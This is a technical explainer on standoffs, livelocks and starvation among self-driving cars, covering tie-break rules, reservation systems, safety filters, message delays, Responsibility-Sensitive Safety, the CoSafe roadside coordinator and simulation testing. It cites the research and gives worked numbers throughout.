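Approximate symmetry is enough to cause a standoff. *LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) traces standoffs to robots having similar distances to their goals, nearly equal speeds and overlapping paths. People settle such encounters with social cues and small movements, but robots can't unless engineers build in some equivalent.

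Excessive caution can stop a car even without symmetry. A robot that plans for the worst possible behaviour of every neighbour may find no safe way to move forward, as Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) note in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*.

### Standoffs, shuffling and endless waiting

Sinhmar and colleagues distinguish a standoff from a livelock, in which the robots keep adjusting their movements but make no progress. Suppose A and C follow the rule "drive if the other car is standing still". Both are standing still, so both start. Each then detects that the other is moving, so both stop, and the cycle repeats.

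One car can also wait forever while the others drive normally, which computer scientists call starvation. If a car passes C's entry to the roundabout every three seconds and C's policy requires a four-second gap, C never gets in.

These failures look different in a test log. In a standoff, all the speeds are zero. Some cars are still moving in a livelock, so engineers have to check how far each car has advanced along its route. Starvation is the easiest to miss because throughput can look healthy, with 20 cars a minute leaving the roundabout, while C sits at the line. Engineers can detect it only by checking the longest time any car has waited.

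### Three robotaxis in Austin

In October 2026, pedestrians filmed three robotaxis, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, blocking one another on a street. Herger (2026) posted the video in *First Robotaxi Triell* on 26 October without naming the city or a cause. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which a user uploaded to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 the next day. According to the article, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides, and the Cybercab got caught up with them.

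According to the person filming, the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of its way. The Cybercab moved back and forth several times without clearing the road. If that description is right, the event was closer to a livelock than to a pure standoff.

凤凰网 blames the blockage on each company's software deciding on its own, unable to negotiate with the others. This is a plausible guess, but the article quotes none of the companies and cites no vehicle data. It also leaves out how long the blockage lasted and how it ended. The cause may instead be that the Cybercab ran out of room behind it, or that its software misjudged the Waymo's path.

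Cars from a single company can block each other too. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, describes a video from December 2025 of two Waymos blocking a third after one slightly collided with the other, which was apparently pulling out of a driveway. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* adds that residents couldn't leave their driveways and that Waymo called the incident a learning opportunity. The cars may have stopped because of the collision, so this case is only weak evidence about how Waymos negotiate.

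An earlier jam in Austin involved about 20 robotaxis from General Motors' Cruise, some of which ended up facing each other. Cruise cited heavy foot and vehicle traffic, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street*. Another Austin incident began when a Waymo turned into the wrong lane, as Alvarez (2026) reported on 4 November in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*.

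A shared message format would probably have helped the three cars in October, but they would also have needed a rule for which one had to reverse.

### Fixed priority and tie-breaks

The simplest remedy is a rule that treats A and C differently, such as "northbound cars go first". It needs no computing and settles the tie before either car enters, but southbound cars wait indefinitely when northbound traffic is heavy.

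Rules based on relative position can also be circular. If four cars reach a crossing together and each must yield to the car on its right, none can start. Chen and Chandra add that rules with a predetermined order don't carry over well to new situations.

Connected cars can use a better rule, in which the car that has waited longest goes first and ties go to the car with the lower identification number. No car waits forever as long as the fleet keeps following this order. But the cars must have the same record of waiting times and identification numbers, or two of them may each calculate that it goes first.

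Cars can break a tie at random, without exchanging messages. Suppose A and C each flip a coin every two seconds and start on heads, stopping again at once if both start. Each round has a 1 in 2 chance that exactly one car goes, so the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is 1 in 32. Chen and Chandra call random disturbances a straightforward solution that often produces inefficient paths. Passengers would also dislike the false starts.

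### Booking the road

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed in 2004 that cars reserve a path through a junction. Each approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed, lane and size to a roadside computer called an intersection manager. The manager divides the junction into small tiles and simulates which tiles the car would occupy and when. If no other car has booked any of those tiles for the same time, the manager grants the reservation. Otherwise the car has to slow down and send another request, and it may not enter until a request succeeds.

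In the narrow street, the whole passage can serve as one tile for cars coming from opposite ends. A 4.6-metre car driving at 5 m/s needs (20 + 4.6) / 5 = 4.9 seconds to clear the 20-metre passage. If A's request arrives first, A gets the next 4.9 seconds, and C arrives a little later, when the passage is empty. The cars can't meet in the middle as long as both keep to their bookings.

First come, first served can waste a lot of capacity. If cars arrive alternately from the two ends, each needs the passage to itself, and only about 12 get through per minute. If the manager instead sends five cars through in one direction, 1.5 seconds apart, they need 10.9 seconds in total, or about 27 cars per minute, but the first car at the other end may have to wait 11 seconds instead of 5. Chen and Chandra also mention auctions, in which cars bid for priority. Auctions are more flexible but require more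 communication.

The layout matters too, since Fang and colleagues' booking system did far better on the merging road than at the roundabout. Some of the vehicles in those tests were not connected, so the results are weak evidence of how Dresner and Stone's design would perform in a fleet where every car makes reservations. A manager at every junction is also hard to justify for five cars that meet in many places.

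### Learning who goes first

Training can also produce an order. In the most direct design, a network gives each car a priority score, the cars exchange their scores, and the car with the highest score announces its command first. The others then plan around it. This also makes the traffic more predictable during training, but exchanging messages in sequence takes time.

Most of the systems covered so far have no explicit score and rely on the reward to teach turn-taking. Xu and colleagues, for example, subtract points for standoffs during training.

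However, policies with one shared network may never learn to break a tie, because the random variation in training soon separates even two cars in mirrored positions. Xu and colleagues turn this variation off when they deploy a policy, which reduces collisions. But A and C then output identical commands if their observations match. Adding an identification number or a random number to the observation would give the policy a way to break the tie.

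A learned order for which car goes first works only among cars that trained together, so fleets from two companies could still block each other on a narrow street.

### Small speed changes before the cars meet

Chen and Chandra's LivePoint system breaks the symmetry earlier, without requiring robots to exchange messages or change paths. At each step, it measures the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative direction of movement. If that angle is below 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, the robots are on course to arrive together, and one of them adjusts its speed.

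The size of the adjustment follows from a short calculation. Suppose two robots of length l are both at distance d from the point where their paths cross, moving at the same speed. The first has to travel d + l to get its whole body past the point, and the second may travel only d in that time. The ratio of their speeds must therefore be at least

(d + l) / d = 1 + l / d

If two cars are each 4.6 metres long, one must be at least 1.1 times as fast as the other at 46 metres from the crossing, and at least twice as fast at 4.6 metres. Chen and Chandra design for the shorter distance, so they require one robot to be at least twice as fast as the other.

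C has to change its speed more on the narrow street because A has to clear the whole passage before C enters. If both are 50 metres from their ends of the passage and A drives at 5 m/s, C has to average 3.4 m/s. If C doesn't slow down until it is 10 metres away, it has to average 1.4 m/s over those 10 metres. Its passengers therefore notice less when it slows down earlier.

Chen and Chandra tested LivePoint on two simulated quadrotors, with 50 runs at a doorway and 50 at an intersection. Both quadrotors got through in every run. They reached their goals after 9.1 and 11.7 seconds at the doorway, and after 6.6 and 9.8 seconds at the intersection. Every competing method failed in every run, as did LivePoint without the speed adjustment. The failures were all collisions, except that a method combining a barrier function with planning several steps ahead ended in a standoff in all 50 runs at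 the intersection.

Every method either always succeeded or always failed, which suggests the runs hardly differed. They are probably closer to two experiments than to a hundred. The quadrotors also had no set limits on speed or acceleration, and the calculation assumes that speeds change instantly, which is impossible for a car.

Chen and Chandra's proof that a unique best speed change exists doesn't cover the exact tie, because it excludes robots with identical velocities. In their simulation, robot 1 always calculates and moves before robot 2, and this fixed order may decide who slows down. Two cars that calculate and move at the same time would need another way to decide.

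### Making indecision unstable

Sinhmar and colleagues published a different approach in October 2026. They design the controller so that a group of robots can't remain undecided, just as a pencil can't stay balanced on its tip. Each robot has a decision value z. A positive z makes it speed up along its path, and a negative z makes it slow down. The value changes according to

τ_z · ż = −ρ_z · z + tanh(u · h)

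τ_u · u̇ = −ρ_u · u + u₀ + κ · z²

Here h is the evidence from nearby traffic. It is positive if the robot is likely to reach the contested stretch first and negative if another robot is, and it gets stronger as the conflict becomes more urgent. The attention value u amplifies this evidence. The τ values set how quickly z and u react, the ρ values set how quickly they fade, u₀ sets the ordinary level of attention, and κ sets how much a developing decision increases attention.

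Suppose A would arrive a tenth of a second before C. A's evidence is slightly positive, so A speeds up slightly while C slows down. Their arrival times move further apart, which strengthens the evidence for both cars. Meanwhile, κ · z² raises u, so the same evidence has a stronger effect. For example, with ρ_z = 1 and h = 0.1, z settles at about 0.10 if u is 1, but at 0.76 if u is 10.

When the conflict is mild, the term −ρ_z · z pulls both decisions back to zero and the robots hardly react. When the conflict becomes urgent, the feedback outweighs this term, and even a tiny difference between A and C grows into a clear order. Once the predicted times no longer overlap, the evidence disappears and both robots return to their normal speed.

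The robots need only the positions and velocities of their neighbours, not messages, fixed priorities or a common clock. Sinhmar and colleagues prove that an order forms in finite time, without collisions, standoffs or livelocks, for any finite number of robots. The proof depends on conditions on how far the robots can sense, how quickly they react and how strongly they can accelerate and brake. The researchers also ran large simulations and hardware experiments, and report that the method scales to complex, crowded scenes.

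But the method handles conflicts between crossing paths, and the narrow street is a different problem. The contested stretch extends a distance of

required clearance / sin(crossing angle)

on either side of the crossing point. With a clearance of 3 metres, that is 3 metres for paths at right angles and 17 metres for paths that cross at 10 degrees. For cars that meet head-on, the sine is zero and the formula breaks down. Sinhmar and colleagues use a separate path planner for direct head-on encounters.

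LivePoint has a similar limitation because it also changes only the robots' speeds. Either idea could help A and C settle their order before they enter, if engineers adapted it to a shared passage. Once both cars are inside, one of them has to reverse, and the car behind it may have to reverse first. It therefore makes sense for a fleet that uses narrow streets to have both a booking or tie-break before the entrance and a reversing manoeuvre for when that fails.

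### A roundabout with 1,264 human drivers

Xu and colleagues tested whether a fleet with a strict safety filter has to be slow by comparing one with human drivers. They used 112 stretches of the Aachen drone footage, containing 1,213 cars and 51 vans that drove 115 kilometres in total. Each simulated replacement was the same size as the original vehicle, entered at the recorded time, position and speed, and followed the same route.

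The vehicles ran ten policies that the researchers had fine-tuned on this roundabout, with the Backup-Horizon filter checking every command.

| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Average time before the merging point | 4.50 s | 2.59 s |
| Average time after the merging point | 9.04 s | 8.80 s |
| Stopped before entering the ring | 13.8% | 2.0% |
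| Time gap with a 50% chance of entering first | 3.89 s | 1.39 s |
| Typical jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No simulated vehicles collided, and all reached their destinations, so there were no lasting standoffs. The layout helps prevent standoffs, since cars on a one-way ring don't meet head-on.

The median travel time fell by 14%, and about 90% of the average saving came before the merging point. In one scene, a car approached at 10 m/s and entered the ring at that speed, ahead of a car already circulating. The human driver it replaced had stopped and waited three seconds.

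As with the shorter time gaps, part of this gain comes from ignoring right of way and part from receiving every car's route. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. A rerun that forbids entering cars from making circulating cars brake would help separate the two.

The faster entries apparently didn't slow the circulating cars on average, since the time after the merging point also fell slightly. But a few cars could still have had to brake repeatedly, which the average would not show.

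The policies gave passengers a less comfortable ride than human drivers did. Their jerk was about four times as high, equivalent to the acceleration changing by 0.37 m/s² every tenth of a second. Neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk, so engineers could probably reduce it, though this might lose some of the time saved. The policies also left smaller minimum gaps between vehicles than people did.

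The comparison assumes that every vehicle is connected and cooperates. Xu and colleagues also left out all footage with pedestrians or cyclists, so no car had to stop at an exit for someone crossing the road. Such stops can quickly back traffic up into the roundabout. With human drivers on the road, the connected cars would have to yield and couldn't count on drivers already in the roundabout to brake for them. The 14% is therefore evidence of what full cooperation could achieve at this roundabout, but a poor forecast for a few connected cars in ordinary traffic.

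### When safety and flow really conflict

The cars in the narrow street can end their standoff without giving up any safety if they agree on an order. Letting A go first and C second is just as safe as keeping both waiting, and both cars arrive sooner. Reducing the required clearance wouldn't help, because the cars would just stop a few centimetres closer together.

Safety and flow conflict when a car has to leave room for something that probably won't happen. Suppose car C follows car A at 10 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and can brake at 6 m/s². If C has to allow for A stopping instantly, it needs a gap of 1 metre for its reaction and 8.3 metres for braking. With cars 4.6 metres long, at most 43 can pass a point each minute. If C can rely on A braking no harder than C itself can, it needs only the 1 metre for its reaction, and the limit rises to 107 cars per minute.

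Better information can therefore improve both traffic flow and safety. If A announces that it will leave the roundabout before reaching C's entry, C can go at once without making anyone brake. If A announces that it will stay on, C can slow down early and avoid a hard stop at the line.

But a message can't shorten the braking distance on a wet road or rule out every surprise. The Backup-Horizon filter can allow small gaps because it predicts that all the cars will brake in a known way. If A hits a wall, it stops faster than it could by braking, and a car 1 metre behind will hit A. A larger gap protects C in that case, but it reduces throughput on every other drive.

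## Handling late messages and cars that do not cooperate

The Backup-Horizon filter's proof assumes that every message arrives complete and without delay. Real messages arrive late or get lost, and most road users don't send any.

### News that arrives 0.3 seconds late

Suppose car C follows car A, both at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). A brakes at 6 m/s², but its message about braking reaches C 0.3 seconds later. Until then, C's software still treats A's speed as constant.

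At constant speed, A would have covered 4.2 metres in that time. It has actually covered

14 · 0.3 − ½ · 6 · 0.3² = 3.93 metres

so C misplaces A by only 0.27 metres. But C also has the wrong speed for A, and that matters much more for predicting where A will stop. Braking from 14 m/s takes 16.3 metres. C's filter adds this to A's assumed position and predicts a stop 20.5 metres from where A began to brake. A really stops after 16.3 metres, so the prediction is off by 4.2 metres.

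For a message of age τ, the position error is ½ · 6 · τ² and the stopping error is 14 · τ. The delay has the same effect as a longer reaction time. If C reacts within 0.1 seconds and can brake as hard as A, it needs a gap of 1.4 metres with instant messages and 5.6 metres with messages that are 0.3 seconds old. The table shows how this limits traffic in one lane of cars 4.6 metres long.

| Age of message | Position error | Stopping error | Most cars per minute |
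|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 140 |
| 0.1 s | 0.03 m | 1.4 m | 114 |
| 0.3 s | 0.27 m | 4.2 m | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 7.0 m | 65 |

Car A could avoid the error by announcing its braking 0.3 seconds before it starts. That works for a planned stop at a red light, but not when a child runs into the road.

Delays of this size are realistic. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds between model cars on Wi-Fi and give 50 to 200 milliseconds for production networks. Their cars send five messages per second, so C's data can be 0.2 seconds old before the next message is due. A network delay of 0.2 seconds raises the maximum age to 0.4 seconds, and each lost message adds another 0.2.

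### Training on late and missing messages

One way to prepare cars for late messages is to make the messages in the simulator as unreliable as real ones. Smith and colleagues trained policies in CARLA with data about other cars that was either a fixed number of steps old or a random zero to five steps old. The policy picks from a short list of manoeuvres, and a barrier-based filter checks the resulting commands. The table shows collisions in 50 test episodes on a simulated highway for versions that used an optimising controller to carry out the manoeuvres or had no filter, and for two earlier methods.

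| Method | Delay in steps | Collisions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random delays, with filter | 0–5 | 0 | 139.7 |
| Trained on a fixed delay, with filter | 2 | 2 | 125.2 |
| Earlier method with filter, no delays in training | 2 | 15 | 75.7 |
| Trained with random observation noise | 2 | 10 | 95.1 |
| Trained on delays, without filter | 2 | 42 | 28.8 |

The filter made the biggest difference. Training on delays also seems to help, although the method with 15 collisions may differ in other ways. The gap between random and fixed delays is too small to support a conclusion. The reward was higher with a fixed delay of five steps (161.9) than with one step (120.2). Older data shouldn't make driving easier, so chance differences between training runs probably account for some of these results.

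Training with random delays still makes sense in principle, because a policy trained on one fixed delay can learn to correct for exactly that delay, which won't help when the network slows down.

A policy can correct for delay more precisely if it knows how old its data is. *DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which studies platoons of connected cars, adds the delay and the car's own recent commands to the observation. Suppose the newest message C has received is 0.3 seconds old and C has been braking since it was sent. The message's age and the braking commands help the network estimate how the gap has changed since then. The method also changes which cars exchange messages, depending on how much the cars affect each other and how well the links are working.

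In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control of CAVs in Mixed Traffic*, Cai and Bouroche (2024) used MAPPO to train five simulated connected cars following a human-driven one along a straight, single-lane road. Some messages were lost during training, and a car that missed one kept using the last message it had received. They measured a congestion index, where values above 2 mean very heavy congestion.

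| Messages lost | MAPPO | Single-agent PPO, same type of command |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.60 |

So traffic got worse gradually instead of breaking down. However, Cai and Bouroche don't report collision counts or test a policy trained on perfect messages, so we can't tell from the experiment how much training on lost messages contributed.

Prediction can replace some of the missing data without learning. *Cooperative driving of mixed autonomy vehicles* describes a controller that compensates for delay by predicting the behaviour of the human-driven cars in a platoon, one after another. But it treats the lead vehicle's behaviour as known, and in the example C has no data about the sudden braking of the car in front.

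### Training against the worst error

Smith and colleagues also prepare their policies for observations that are wrong for other reasons, such as sensor errors. Besides the critic, they train a second network that estimates the reward if an observation error leads the policy to choose a bad action.

Suppose C's data lists A's speed as 14 m/s, but A has slowed to 12.2 m/s. "Keep going" may be the best action at 14 m/s and a poor one at 12.2 m/s, while "slow down a little" is acceptable at both speeds. Training that takes the second network into account favours slowing down.

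This training made little difference on its own. Without the filter, policies had 42 collisions with this training and 45 without it. The training may help more with a filter, but the published comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

### Keeping room for old data

A filter can widen its safety margins as messages get older. The natural rule is to add speed times message age, so at 14 m/s C would add 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second.

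But C has to add this room before a message fails to arrive. Suppose A sends ten messages per second and C leaves room only for data up to 0.1 seconds old. If the next message gets lost, C needs another 1.4 metres. If A has already started braking, it's too late to create that space.

Engineers therefore have to pick a maximum age for the data. C always keeps enough room for data of that age, and brakes if its newest message gets any older. A low maximum lets cars drive closer together but causes a lot of unnecessary braking. If 10% of messages are lost at random, C will miss two in a row about every 11 seconds, three about every two minutes and four about every 19 minutes. To get through three losses in a row without braking, C must keep room for data 0.4 seconds old, or 5.6 metres. Together with the 1.4 metres for C's own reaction, this limits the lane to 72 cars per minute. Real losses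 often come in bursts, for example when a truck blocks the signal, so long runs of lost messages will be more common than these figures.

Smith and colleagues' filter also widens its margins, assuming that delays stay below a known limit. Two collisions still occurred with the fixed two-step delay. Smith and colleagues don't explain them, but their barrier condition has the same weakness as the one-step filters described earlier, and wider margins don't guarantee that a safe command exists.

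C can also fall back on its own sensors. Radar measures A's distance and speed, so C can detect the braking without waiting for a message. But A may block C's view of the car ahead of it, and no sensor can measure A's intended exit. C then has to drive more cautiously, and may still crash. With communication switched off, Smith and colleagues' model cars drove more slowly and sometimes collided.

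### Which radios cars have in 2026

Two competing families of radio can send messages between cars. One is based on Wi-Fi and is called DSRC in the United States and Car2X or WLANp at Volkswagen. The other, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), comes from mobile phone technology but can also connect cars directly. A car with only one kind can't exchange messages with a car that has only the other.

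The United States is abandoning DSRC. *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), from the FCC, the country's radio regulator, ends DSRC use after 14 December 2026 and makes C-V2X the only permitted standard for connected-vehicle services in this band. Few drivers will notice the change because DSRC deployment has been "extremely sparse" over two decades, according to the FCC.

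C-V2X is still at an early stage there too. In 2025, carmakers were moving from pilot projects towards production designs, according to *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone* (2025) from 5GAA, an industry association that promotes the technology. *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), a newsletter from the US Department of Transportation, describes three sites in a $60 million federal programme. By September 2026, the Texas and Utah sites had shown that their systems were ready for the next phase, but the Arizona site had not yet done so. The demonstrations covered uses such as red-light warnings and priority for emergency vehicles, but not cars agreeing on who goes first.

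Europe has more equipped cars. Volkswagen had built 2.3 million vehicles with the Wi-Fi-based system by late 2025, according to *It starts with a signal* (2025) from CARIAD, the group's software company. The cars can exchange positions and warnings when they are up to 800 metres apart, but only if the driver has switched the system on. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* adds that more than 1,000 roadworks trailers in Germany and the whole Austrian motorway network have matching equipment.

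China has the most ambitious government programme, with over 11,000 roadside units and full coverage in 20 cities. Yet TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports that only around 4% of vehicles had C-V2X in 2025, and forecasts about 25% by 2030 if government requirements become stricter. Even if 4% of all cars on the road had C-V2X, both cars would have it in only about one in 600 random encounters.

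A fleet operator can install the same radio in all its own cars, but for many years most of the other cars that the fleet meets will not send any messages.

### When other road users don't run the filter

In the earlier example of the Backup-Horizon filter, C could use 76 centimetres of the shared margin and A could use 24. If a human drives A, nothing stops A from using more than its 24 centimetres. The filter also predicts that A can brake along a known route, but a human driver may speed up or turn instead. The proof then fails at its first step, because braking no longer guarantees that C stays clear of A.

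The guarantee between two fleet cars can still hold, since it depends only on those two cars following permitted commands. If C brakes for a cyclist, the fleet car behind it still has room to stop. But if C swerves around the cyclist, or a crash stops it faster than its brakes could, this guarantee fails too.

Another company's self-driving car may be no easier to deal with than a human driver. It may broadcast its position but not its route, or use a filter with different limits. C therefore needs an assumption about what the other car might do.

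The strictest option is to allow for everything physically possible. Suppose C is driving around the roundabout at 10 m/s and a human driver, H, is waiting at an entry with the front of the car 2 metres from C's path. H should yield, but could pull out at any moment. Accelerating at 3 m/s², H would reach C's path in 1.15 seconds.

C needs 9.3 metres to stop, including a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. Once it is closer than that, it has to get past before H can reach its path. C is 4.6 metres long and H's car is 1.8 metres wide, so this takes

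(9.3 + 4.6 + 1.8) / 10 = 1.57 seconds

which is too long. Driving more slowly shortens C's stopping distance, but C then spends more time in front of H. Even at the best steady speed, about 8.8 m/s, C needs 1.56 seconds. Under this assumption, C couldn't pass a waiting car at any steady speed, and the roundabout would jam.

The second option is to predict what H will probably do. If H has waited for several seconds and isn't moving, a prediction model will forecast that H will stay put, and C drives on. This keeps traffic moving but doesn't guarantee that H will stay put. If the forecast is wrong once in 10,000 passes and a fleet of ten cars makes 1,000 passes a day, it will be wrong once every ten days on average. Most of these errors won't lead to a crash, because C can still brake, but some might.

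### Limiting what others may reasonably do

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a third option, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines the limits of reasonable behavior for each road user. C has to be safe against any behavior within those limits, but is not responsible for a crash caused by someone else exceeding them.

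For a car following another, RSS gives a minimum gap:

gap = v · t + ½ · a · t² + (v + a · t)² / (2 · b) − u² / (2 · c)

Here v is C's speed, u is A's speed, and t is C's reaction time. During that time, C may accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder, while A brakes no harder than c. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

If both cars drive at 14 m/s, with t = 0.1 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², the gap depends mostly on c.

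| Hardest braking expected of A | Minimum gap | Most cars per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 2.1 m | 125 |
| 8 m/s² | 6.2 m | 78 |
| A may stop instantly | 18.5 m | 36 |

The last row is the worst-case assumption. RSS lets engineers choose an assumption like the one in the second row, which covers hard braking by an ordinary car but not A hitting a wall. At the roundabout, RSS lets C pass H, the waiting driver, because H has to yield. If H pulls out anyway, C still has to brake as soon as it can.

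*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to show that the RSS following distance prevents lengthwise collisions. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019) likewise limits its guarantees to traffic in which everyone complies, and explains that the rules are meant to avoid driving so defensive that it blocks traffic.

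But people do break the rules, and it doesn't help an injured cyclist that C was not to blame. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends the approach by arguing that no car can ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour alone. It cites a related method that calculates everywhere another road user could reach, excluding behaviour that would make that person solely responsible for a crash.

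That argument is right about what is possible, but it doesn't settle where the limits should be. A small fleet could use the shared filter among its own cars and RSS for everyone else, with wider limits for cyclists and pedestrians. The drawback would be slower traffic wherever people are close to the road.

### CoSafe: a roadside computer that steps in

*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for traffic that includes cars from several companies as well as people. A roadside computer monitors the whole junction and takes over only the self-driving cars whose plans look unsafe. The roadside computer runs three modules, and each car runs a fourth.

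The first module, cooperative perception, combines sensor data from the cars and the roadside. It predicts where each human driver, cyclist and pedestrian will go over the next three seconds. The self-driving cars upload their own plans.

The hazard assessment module checks for likely collisions, missed stop signals, and cars that stand still without a good reason. It also looks for standoffs by recording which road user each stopped car is waiting for. A loop in these records, such as A waiting for C while C waits for A, indicates a standoff.

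The third module gives each unsafe car a set of possible paths, always including one that brakes, and searches for a combination of paths that don't conflict. It also stores who yields to whom, so that the order doesn't keep flipping and leave the cars shuffling back and forth. A switch in each car selects the assigned path if there is one, and the car's own plan otherwise.

Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe with seven existing driving systems in CARLA. The benchmark has 46 routes, each with two to eight self-driving cars and simulated people. The table shows total violations across all seven systems.

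| Violation | Without CoSafe | With CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 371 | 30 |
| Missed stop signal | 12 | 0 |
| Standoff | 56 | 18 |
| Car stalled | 53 | 12 |
| Total | 492 | 60 |

Collisions fell by 87.8% across all the driving systems, and by 82% without the two that caused about three quarters of the original collisions. When Wang and colleagues mixed cars with three different driving systems on the same routes, collisions fell from 51 to 9.

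Much of CoSafe's benefit comes from coordinating the cars. On three of the driving systems, the researchers tested ARGUS, an earlier program that takes over each car separately. ARGUS cut collisions from 296 to 61 but raised standoffs from 14 to 40, because cars yielded without information about what the others would do. CoSafe had 20 collisions and 8 standoffs. In another test, with one driving system, each unsafe car picked its own best path instead of a jointly chosen one. There were 82 collisions, compared with 21 when nothing intervened.

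Many of the remaining standoffs happen when cars are already too close for any forward path to work. CoSafe can't make a car reverse, so it stops them all. With one driving system, collisions fell from 133 to 6 while standoffs rose from 1 to 5. This is a good tradeoff for the passengers, but someone still has to move the stopped cars off the road.

When CoSafe intervenes, a cycle takes about 80 milliseconds on average, enough for a car at 14 m/s to travel 1.1 metres. That time covers the computing but not the radio link, so Wang and colleagues also delayed or dropped the instructions sent to cars running one of the driving systems. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

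| Instructions to the cars | Driving score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None (CoSafe off) | 71 | 34 |
| On time | 92 | 3 |
| 250 ms late | 90 | 8 |
| 500 ms late | 83 | 12 |
| 30% lost | 90 | 8 |

Late instructions are much better than none, and a car that receives nothing follows its own plan. But the test disrupted only the messages from the roadside computer to the cars. If the cars' uploads also arrived late, the computer would plan with old data.

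CoSafe relies on predictions, so it offers no guarantee when a person does something unexpected. It also needs a roadside computer at every junction and companies willing to let it steer their cars. Even with both, 60 violations in a few hundred simulated routes would be far too many for public roads.

### Messages that are false

A message can also arrive on time but be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or someone wants to cause trouble. If a device by the road sends messages as if it were a car braking hard in front of C, C may stop unnecessarily. A false report that A is still moving is more dangerous, because C may not stop when it needs to.

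Digital signatures can prove that a message comes from a registered device and that nobody has altered it, but not that its content is true. 5GAA (2025) notes in its guide to the FCC's rules for C-V2X that the rules contain no cybersecurity requirements because other US government departments are working on the subject.

Cars can check messages against what sensors detect. CoSafe does part of this by matching each reported car to an object in the combined sensor data, and it leaves out any car that has no match. But after finding a match, it uses the position and speed from the message, so it would accept a false speed from a real car. An attacker could also falsify the part of the sensor data that comes from the cars themselves.

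Wang and colleagues tested the matching as part of the whole system, with honest senders. Smith and colleagues trained against wrong observations, but also without a deliberate attacker. Until there are tests with deliberate attackers, it seems safer to let a message make C more cautious at any time, but shorten C's gap only when C's own sensor readings match the message.

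## Testing in simulation

A simulator lets engineers put a finished fleet through thousands of hours of traffic before any real car moves. A fleet can do well in such a test by luck, by having practised on the same road, or by hardly moving. Six steps guard against most of these mistakes:

1. Write down the pass marks before training starts.
2. Freeze the policy, the filter and all their settings.
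3. Test on maps and at traffic densities that differ from those in training.
4. Repeat the tests with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.
5. Replace some of the cars with unfamiliar partners.
6. Search deliberately for failures.

### Pass marks

A policy that averages three crashes per test still has a 5% chance of finishing a test without any. If engineers test 20 such policies, the chance that at least one finishes without a crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they then pick that policy and report its crash-free result, they make it look safer than it is, because the result was due to luck.

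Developers need one set of scenes for choosing a policy and a separate set, used only once, for the final test. If the policy fails and they retrain it or change the filter's λ, they need fresh scenes for the next final test. Setting the pass marks in advance also stops them from lowering a mark the fleet has just missed.

The table gives one possible set for five connected cars at a roundabout. The numbers are examples, and a real project would have to set its own.

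| Measure | Example pass mark | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | None in 75,000 km | Parked cars never collide |
| Near misses (steps at which the cars could no longer all brake safely) | None with working messages | Real brakes may be weaker than the simulated ones |
| Throughput | At least 90% of human drivers' | One car that never gets in hardly lowers it |
| Longest wait | 60 seconds | Charging into small gaps shortens it |
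| Filter interventions | Under 5% of commands | A filter that misses danger also intervenes rarely |
| Fallbacks | Under 1 per 1,000 decisions | Braking rarely doesn't mean braking in time |
| Jerk | At most twice human drivers' | A smooth average can hide an emergency stop |

The filter comparison by Xu and colleagues shows why testing a fleet requires several measures. The fixed-horizon filter matched the Backup-Horizon filter on collisions and fallbacks, and only the near-miss measure showed a difference between them. In 14 of the fixed-horizon filter's 60 runs, the cars reached a state from which they could no longer all brake safely, and the backup value fell as low as −1.21 metres.

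A simpler definition of a near miss, such as any gap below half a metre, would be less useful for a fleet. Connected cars can pass close to each other safely when each has the other's route, so this definition would count many harmless passes.

The longest recorded wait also depends on how long the test lasts. A one-minute run is too short to record a 90-second wait, so engineers need longer runs and should also count the waits of cars that are still waiting at the end.

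### New roads, densities and seeds

The policy frozen for testing has to be the version that will drive, because the collision rate in a training log can be far from that of the finished policy. Xu and colleagues' policies try random variations during training but not afterwards. At the end of training with the Backup-Horizon penalty, the cars collided 0.38 to 0.64 times per kilometre, depending on the map. Without the random variations, cars driven by the same policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre on their training map.

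These policies collided far more often on the map they hadn't trained on. That map had a different type of junction, which makes it a harder test than a second roundabout. Engineers should run such tests with the filter off as well as on, because a good filter can hide how poorly the policy drives on a new road.

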